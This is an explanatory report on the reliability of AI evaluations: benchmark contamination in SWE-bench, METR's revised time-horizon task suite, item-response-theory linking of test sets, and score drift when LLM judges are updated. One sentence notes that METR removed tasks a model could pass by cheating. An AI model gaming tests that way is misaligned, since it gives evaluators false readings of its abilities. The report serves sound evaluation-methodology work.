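Leaks made some of the faulty tasks passable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue did not name, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's later history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

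A higher score on SWE-bench Verified could therefore mean better programming or better recall of the original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks. OpenAI had found a few leaks in the newer set, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, with five engineers on each task, the count was 249.

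Some faults could raise scores, because the tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers found this problem about twice as often as the agents did. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 sound tasks remain, but a pass rate of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 75 of those must have been on broken tasks. A team can't correct for this by adding a fixed allowance to every score, because some faults help a system and others hurt it.

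### How METR replaced its tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, kept its measure but changed most of the test set behind it. Its measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled human would need. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

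METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also edited 53 existing tasks, changing the task definition, the estimate of human time, or both. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The other 102 original tasks were unchanged and make up less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that would take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

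METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer available, some could not use the new tools without major changes, and some had been too far behind the leading models of their time to affect the trend. The estimates for individual models moved in both directions:

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
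| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so horizons seemed to grow by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the main reason for the change is probably that the new tasks have a somewhat different spread of difficulty.

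For models released since 2024, the new suite reduced the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89, a change that a reader could easily mistake for faster progress in AI itself. One blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, called the faster estimate the most relevant part of the update and contrasted it with the old doubling time of seven months. Most of that contrast comes from comparing different periods, because the seven-month figure covered the whole period since 2019.

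New tasks can change the horizon because human time, the common scale for all tasks, is an uneven guide to what AI finds hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both GPT-4 versions had horizons in or near that two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success can move the estimate a long way. This may be why their figures fell so far.

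METR changed its harness at the same time, from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks with both. The estimated horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
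|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

METR then compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved further, but its task-by-task difference was not significant. On the new tasks, the harness made almost no difference. METR concluded that new tasks and random variation explained most of the changes in its estimates, and the harness only a small part.

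### When the new suite ran out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, although no task or answer had changed.

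METR showed how fragile the figures had become by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed the 50% line at a longer task length. Separately, METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions were public, and the horizon fell to about seven hours. The difference came almost entirely from strong results on five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the drop may only show how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

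Errors in human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. Moving to the new suite changed the trend more because it lowered GPT-4's estimates and raised GPT-5's.

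In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

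METR also added open-ended tasks. In one, Newsroom America reported, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Such tasks can show abilities that automatic scoring misses, but because people score them instead of a program, a team cannot simply add the results to the old trend line.

### Putting two test sets on one scale

Running one old system on both versions of a test shows that the versions differ, but not how to convert other systems' scores. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. If another system scored 40% on the original, adding the same 17 points would predict 57% on Verified, while multiplying by the same ratio would predict 83%.

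Examination boards have a similar problem when they compare students who took different versions of an exam. They link the versions through questions that appear in both or students who take both. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, AI evaluators have an advantage because a model can answer every question in both versions, which few students could do.

*Item response theory* is the standard method for turning such overlaps into a common scale. It estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each item from the record of who passed what. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

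P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

Suppose every item in an old test set has difficulty 0 and a reference release scores 73% on it, which gives that release an ability of 1. The same release scores only 27% on the new set, so the new items must have difficulty 2. A new release then scores 50% on the new set, which gives it an ability of 2, and the formula predicts that it would have scored 88% on the old set. Adding the reference release's 46-point drop to the new release's score would give 96%, and multiplying by the ratio of the reference release's two scores would give an impossible 135%.

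Real test sets contain items of varying difficulty, and software estimates all the difficulties together. A common extension, the two-parameter model, also gives each item a *discrimination*, a measure of how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. An item that strong systems fail more often than weak ones has negative discrimination, and its reference answer may well be wrong. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), Land and Bikel have used item response theory in this way to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous items.

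METR's curve has the same form as these models, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time instead of estimating it from AI systems' results. Human time in effect links the suites, so METR can add a task without rerunning every old system, but the shifts in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates show that the link is imprecise.

Item response theory makes strong assumptions. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, both the Rasch and the two-parameter models imply that a system with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. This is a poor description of two systems if one is better at mathematics and the other at law, so some methods estimate several abilities for each system.

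### Adding new tests without rerunning old models

One way to link a growing collection of tests is to estimate every ability and difficulty again whenever a new test arrives. This becomes expensive, and it also shifts the scale, so last year's abilities no longer mean the same thing. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, apply an alternative from educational testing called *fixed parameter calibration*:

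1. Use the answers of many reference models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in the first dataset.
2. Group similar items and choose one from each group as a link item. (The usual name is "anchor item", but these are questions for systems to answer, unlike the human-scored answers in an anchor set for judges.)
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate the parameters of its items while keeping those of the existing link items fixed. Then choose link items from the new dataset too.
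4. Test each new model on the link items alone, estimate its abilities, and use them to predict its score on the full collection.

Habba and colleagues tried this on six well-known datasets, with results from 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with results from 428. Using 100 link items per dataset, they predicted full scores with an average error of two to three percentage points, and the error did not grow as they added datasets. This is accurate enough for a release ten points above its acceptance threshold, but the team should run the whole test for a release only one point above it.

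Calibration has a modest advantage over random sampling. On the six datasets, predictions from 100 link items had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.91 for the average score on 100 random items. With 50 items for each MMLU subject, random sampling did slightly better, at 0.91 against 0.90 for calibration. The stronger reason to use calibration is that it puts models on one scale even when they were evaluated on different tests.

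The method also needs many reference models. On the six datasets, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable with about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. A company with only five past releases of its own product would have to add public models.

Habba and colleagues added their datasets in random order, so their results do not show how well link items remain reliable over years of new training data. If the solutions to some link items leak, newer models will seem more able than they are. A check from *differential item functioning*, the study of items that behave differently for different groups, can help find the leaked items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses such a check on translated benchmarks. It aligns the difficulty scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking is most stable across languages, then tests whether each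 remaining item has shifted.

The same approach could compare an item's difficulty for older and newer models. If newer models are better overall, most items will become easier by a similar amount, and a leaked item will stand out because its difficulty will drop much more. But if most of the link items leaked together, the leak would look like general progress and the check would miss it.

Link items must also be the right difficulty for the models being tested. A model that passes all of them could be slightly or far better than the hardest item requires, and the Rasch formula gives no finite estimate of its ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item only if at least one model in its reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. When a new model falls outside the range of these items, the method generates new items near the limit of that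 model's ability and places them on the existing scale.

### When old models can no longer run

Linking two test sets through common systems requires those systems to still be available. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. It could not run every older model, and for its long-term trend it reused the old-suite estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined trend shows a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original. This is weak evidence that the two suites agree, because the three earliest points are identical in both trends and strongly influence the slope.

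Stored outputs let a team rescore old answers with a corrected key or a new judge, but they contain no answers to questions written later. Even an edited instruction can make a coding agent's stored attempt useless, since the agent might have acted differently with the new version. Models with downloadable weights are safer as reference releases because a vendor can't withdraw a copy the team has saved, but the team must still keep a harness that can run them.

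A programme that has lost its old systems can still run its current release on both test sets. This works only if the old set is in good condition, and teams usually replace a set because it is not. If the current release passes every old item, its result gives almost no information about how the two scales compare. If it has memorised some old items, the resulting error carries into later comparisons.

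In the Rasch example, suppose the current release has a true ability of 1 but scores 88% on the old set because of leaked answers, which makes its ability look like 2. It scores 50% on the new set, so the team concludes the new items have difficulty 2, when their real difficulty is 1. The next release has no leaked answers and scores 73% on the new set. The team estimates its ability as 3 and reports the equivalent of 95% on the old set instead of the correct 88%.

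A team therefore does best to link the new set to the old one before the old one fails. It can introduce the new set while several systems still score in the middle range on both, run them all on both sets, and save the results for each item. If it waits until scores on the old set reach the ceiling or a vendor announces that it is retiring a model, it may have to start a new series with no reliable conversion to the old one.

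## What happens to scores when the judge is updated or replaced?

If the judge changes, a programme's scores can change even when its test set, stored answers and threshold stay the same. The team may choose to change the judge, for example by moving to a newer model, or the vendor may change it, possibly without the team ever finding out.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is an online service that rates how toxic text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and researchers soon began using it to judge language model outputs. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time and told users it could not announce every update. Users could not request an older version.

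Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the retraining in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that Perspective had first scored in 2020. The number of toxic openings (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings lost the toxic label, and 232 gained it.

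Many of these changes were corrections. The old version gave a score of 0.87 to an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new version gave it 0.01. But a language model that wrote the same text in both years would have seemed much less toxic in 2023.

HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding new language models and compares them with earlier ones, stored each model's toxicity score from the day it was tested. Its ranking therefore mixed scores from different versions of the Perspective toxicity classifier. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. The scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although the share of its outputs that counted as toxic fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

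The change could also have affected whether a system passed a fixed threshold. UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity. Rescoring the same outputs a few months later gave 23.6%. If a programme had required a score below 30%, UDDIA would have failed on the first scoring and passed on the second. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

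They could measure this only because other researchers had published the outputs as well as the scores. They recommended that benchmarks like HELM keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control set's scores have changed.

By 2026, much research depended on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It criticises Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a changelog, which left researchers unable to compare results from different times.

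Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score a new release on the old scale or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, so a team can run a replacement judge on the same snippets and compare the scores. The archive doesn't cover a team's own test outputs, which the team would have to score before the shutdown.

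### Is a newer or larger judge a better one?

Many programmes now use a language model as the judge, and vendors release new models every few months. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests whether a better model is also a better judge, using four datasets with human labels. The judge chose the better of two answers in three of the datasets and gave single answers one of three grades in the fourth.

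The study followed two upgrade paths: four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Comparing each judge with the next one in its path, on each of the three datasets with pairs of answers, gave 18 comparisons.

Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, with 4 billion parameters, was the only step that brought a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did so on two of the three datasets. On LLMBar, which contains pairs designed to mislead a judge, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The smallest model had done worse than guessing, so this shows only that a very weak judge is easy to improve on. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on any dataset, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

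Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the largest improved accuracy on some datasets but not others. Accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but went from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. Teams therefore have to test a new judge on their own kind of task.

Similar accuracy also doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each judges 75% of pairs correctly but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they will disagree on half of all pairs. The judges may also have different biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers on LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict 32% of the time and the MiniMax judges 12% to 15%. If a programme always shows the new release's answer first, replacing the judge could change how much the release gains or loses from its position.

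### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang, whose comparison of judge versions came up earlier, looked more closely at what happens to individual scores. They describe a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant that makes the judge more lenient or strict overall, and g converts the result into a final score. An update can change any of these:

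- A change in b moves the *origin*. Scores rise or fall together, but the items stay in the same order.
- A change in w can alter the *order*. Some items overtake others because the judge now cares more about what they do well.
- If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution*. It gives good and bad items almost the same score.

In a hypothetical example, an old judge weights soundness at 75% and novelty at 25%, and a proposal needs a score of 7 for approval. The last three columns show possible replacements. One adds a point to every score, another weights soundness and novelty equally, and the last gives every proposal a 7.

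| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The old judge approves only A. When the origin moves, A, B and C all pass, but raising the threshold to 8 restores the original decision. When the order changes, B passes and A fails, and A cannot pass at any threshold unless B also passes. When the judge loses resolution, every proposal passes at a threshold of 7 and none passes at 8.

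The average score would be a poor way to tell these three changes apart. It falls only from 5.75 to 5.5 when the order changes, so that change looks the most harmless. It rises by 1 when the origin moves and by 1.25 when resolution disappears, so a team looking only at averages might treat those two as the same problem.

### What three version changes did

Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the papers and identified flaws in some of them. Of the proposals, 48 served as an anchor set: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The judges were adjacent versions of three open-weight models, which Zhang and Yang stored and ran themselves so that no vendor could alter them during the study. Zhang and Yang fixed the main analyses before seeing the results. They collected 14,882 judge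 responses, including those from the follow-up experiments.

The table shows what changed with each new version. Shifts and gaps are in standard deviations. All figures except those in the two anchor rows come from a larger pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral).

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
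| Average shift, pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old and new (Kendall's tau) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Updating Qwen mostly shifted its scores by a uniform amount. The newer version was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and on the pool, and it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the older version did.

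Updating Gemma changed how it ranked the proposals. Its average score on the pool shifted by an amount small enough to be due to chance, but only because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version, Gemma 4, was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4 agreed best of the six judges with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A team that adopted it would have had a better judge but could not have compared its new scores directly with its old ones.

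The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so the score no longer distinguished between most of them. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated sound anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's count did. A programme that kept only the scores would have seen a judge that appeared to be working normally but had become somewhat more lenient.

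The collapse depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in the scores, while changing the randomness of the model's answers made almost no difference. When the same two Mistral versions reviewed computer code, the new one was much more lenient than the old, but its scores did not collapse. Qwen's shift almost disappeared on code. An update's effect on one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

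All these shifts may have occurred because newer models know more. To test this on Qwen and Gemma, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of each model the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions hardly changed, and lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. But the relevant lists left out most of what the reviewers had criticised, so better evidence might have brought the versions closer.

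### Why recalibration repairs only a moved origin

Teams usually recalibrate when the judge changes. They have both judges score the same set of items, find a formula that converts old scores into new ones, and apply it to the old results or to the threshold. If the new judge scores every item one point higher, the formula adds one point.

No formula can convert old scores into new ones when the order has changed. In the example, the old judge gave B and C a 6 each, and the new one gives them 7 and 5. A formula that uses only the old score has to turn both sixes into the same number, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. The information that separates B from C is in the criteria, and the old score no longer contains it. When resolution is lost, a formula is easy to find but useless, because it converts every old score into a 7.

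Zhang and Yang tried recalibration on Qwen and Gemma. They decided before the test that a straight line fitted to 24 anchors should remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. Recalibration failed to meet this modest standard for both models, partly because of the choice of anchors. The old Gemma had scored all of them between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range for fitting a line.

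They then fitted the formula to random samples from the pool instead. With 40 or more proposals, it typically removed 76% to 81% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, even 80 proposals were usually too few to meet the two-thirds standard.

Recalibration did almost nothing for individual proposals. For both models, even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far proposals' scores moved. When Zhang and Yang ran the judges a second time, largely the same proposals moved most between Gemma versions (a correlation of 0.81), so Gemma's reordering was real. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the variation was noise that no formula could have removed.

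### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that a team can run before it lets a new judge score anything important. It takes about 200 judge calls, roughly enough for the old and new judges to score 48 anchors twice each. The anchors must come from the team's own field and include known good and known bad items. The team then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Trigger | Action |
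|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the new scores are the same, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The old and new judges' rankings agree less with each other than either judge's ranking agrees with its own on a second run | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
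| Has the origin moved? | The judges disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors | Recalibrate using the anchors |

The resolution check needs both of its triggers. Mistral's gap of 0.24 was so close to the limit of 0.30 that when Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, the gap fell below the limit only about half the time. The share of identical scores was far past its own limit, so that trigger would have caught the problem easily.

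After fixing the thresholds, Zhang and Yang tried the audit on two dated versions of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter. It still clearly separated sound anchors from flawed ones, but the two judges disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors. The recommendation was to recalibrate.

To check this, they had both judges score the 220 proposals in the pool. The shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the judges disagreed on whether to accept a proposal in 33% of cases. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%.

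With so few anchors, the audit's recommendation can depend on just two of them. The 12.5% disagreement rate represents six of the 48 anchors. With two fewer disagreements, the rate would have been 8.3% and the audit would not have recommended recalibration, even though a third of the decisions in the pool changed. Zhang and Yang advise scoring a larger sample when a result falls near a threshold.

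The test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 applied only the thresholds for resolution and origin, not the order check. The two judges' rankings of the anchors agreed with a tau of 0.85, while each judge agreed with itself at 0.89 or better. Under the order check, applied literally, this would have counted as a change of order, and the recommendation would have been to rescore. Whether recalibrating or rescoring is more useful depends on how the programme uses its scores. Recalibration can help a team that accepts everything above a threshold, but not one that picks the best 30%, because converting all the scores with the same increasing formula doesn't change their order.

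A second trial compared DeepSeek's flash and pro models, since a team might move from a cheaper model to a stronger one. The pro model was more lenient by 0.42 standard deviations, and the audit again recommended recalibration. Nobody has checked that recommendation on a larger pool. Across the five pairs, some replacements were stricter and others more lenient, so teams can't simply adjust scores on the assumption that newer judges are harsher.

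Zhang and Yang acknowledge three limits of the audit. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data from the open-weight models, so only the two later pairs count as independent tests. Five pairs are too few to show how often each kind of change occurs. They also did not field-test the audit on a switch between models from different companies, which is likely to be harder. When they compared judges from different model families on the same proposals, 40% to 77% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

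### How much does a judge disagree with itself?

Some of the turnover in these results would have happened without any update. Zhang and Yang ran each open-weight judge over the pool a second time and counted how much of its own top 30% changed:

| Judge | Old version, run twice | New version, run twice | Old version against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 24% | 29% | 38% |
| Gemma | 24% | 11% | 52% |
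| Mistral | 38% | 3% | 34% |

The version change added about 12 points to the average turnover between repeated runs for Qwen and about 35 points for Gemma. The Gemma increase is strong evidence that its new version ranks proposals differently.

The Mistral figures are harder to interpret. The new version looks extremely stable only because nearly all the proposals are tied and the software breaks ties the same way each time. The turnover between versions was 34% in this comparison and 59% in the earlier table, and ties probably account for much of that difference too. Since the old version replaced 38% of its own selection on a second run, the 59% is weak evidence about the effect of the update. The fact that 93% of scores had a single value is much better evidence that something had gone wrong.

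Other studies have found similar noise in judges that nobody had updated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The judges were almost perfectly consistent on many pairs and close to random on a few, so the average is somewhat misleading. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied which came first, so verdicts would probably differ less often on a typical test set.

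A common remedy is to set the judge's *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. In practice, small differences remain because providers process many customers' requests together on different machines, which slightly changes the calculations. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses.

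Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider used its default of 1. Some answers near the pass mark passed in about half of 20 identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero helped, but one or two of the seven borderline answers still changed between runs. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so that fix isn't available for them. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found that a lower temperature made scores more stable for GPT-4o and Gemini but had little or inconsistent effect on two earlier Claude models.

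The amount of noise also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the results of marking student work five times at temperature zero. About 90% of answers to short questions got the same mark every time, compared with only about 10% of essays. The noise can be large enough to matter to the student. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a paper on grading programming homework, one student's total for unchanged work varied by 6.5 points over five runs with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

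Noise affects single decisions much more than averages. Suppose a judge's score for each answer varies at random by half a standard deviation. Over 300 answers, the errors mostly cancel, and the average varies by about 0.03 standard deviations (0.5 divided by the square root of 300). Qwen's shift of 0.33 is about eleven times as large.

Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict also reduces noise. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs on average to match the majority of 50 runs with 95% probability. A majority verdict is more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%, because the judge tended to make the same mistakes each time.

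### What pinning a version does and doesn't secure

*Pinning* means requesting a specific version of a judge, such as the GPT-5.4 release dated 5 March 2026, instead of whatever the vendor currently offers under a general name. Using a general name can be risky because the model behind it may change. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this may happen with OpenAI's free moderation classifier, which is offered under a name ending in "latest".

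A team that pins its judge can choose when to move to a new version. It can run an audit first, score some answers with both judges, and record which version produced each result, none of which Perspective's users could do.

Pinning a judge that runs on someone else's computers depends on the provider keeping it the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheap way to check this. They sent the letter "x" to a model every hour and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting jump suggests that the model or the way it runs has changed.

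Researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. A company hosting an open-weight model can change how it runs the model or which copy it uses, even though anyone can download a fixed copy. When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, one replied that it made changes regularly but could not share details.

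A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detected model changes using only the model's replies. It looked for prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two first words, since even a tiny change in the model can shift the split. It found lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. In one case, the provider's changelog showed that it had started sending requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice the size. A team that had pinned the smaller model as its judge would have been using the larger one.

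Most of the suspected changes have no such explanation, and their effect on a judge's scores is unknown. Both methods can detect changes far too small to matter to most programmes. An alarm is a reason to rescore some anchors, because only the new scores can show whether the judge has drifted.

The most secure way to pin a judge is to download an open-weight model and run it on the team's own machines. The team also has to save the prompt, the temperature, the software that runs the model and anything else that affects the scores. Saving the exact prompt matters because a harmless-looking rewording had a large effect on the new Mistral model. Even then, scores may vary slightly between runs. If the judge is hosted, the vendor can eventually withdraw the pinned version, so the team needs to compare it with a successor while both are still available.

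Pinning also preserves the judge's flaws. In the physics study, the model's repeated rankings of the same essays correlated at about 0.85 with each other but only about 0.1 with the human ranking. Freezing that judge would keep its scores fairly consistent without making them more useful. No form of pinning helps when the judge stays the same but the answers change.

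## Can a judge drift when nothing in it has been changed?

A frozen judge can still agree with people less often after a year. The systems it grades may now write different answers, users may ask for different things, or the company may have changed its policy on what a good answer is. Strictly speaking, this is dataset drift causing judge error, so an anchor set won't reveal it.

When an unchanged judge makes more errors on a new release, the result can look like progress. Suppose a release answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The release scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. The next release also answers 80% correctly, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. It scores 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.80, the team would reject the first release and approve the second, although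 they are equally accurate.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Some teams fine-tune a small model as their judge by training it further on examples of good judging. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such judges assess answers from newer models.

The study used about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known solutions. It sorted models into an older, weaker group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved about 45%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

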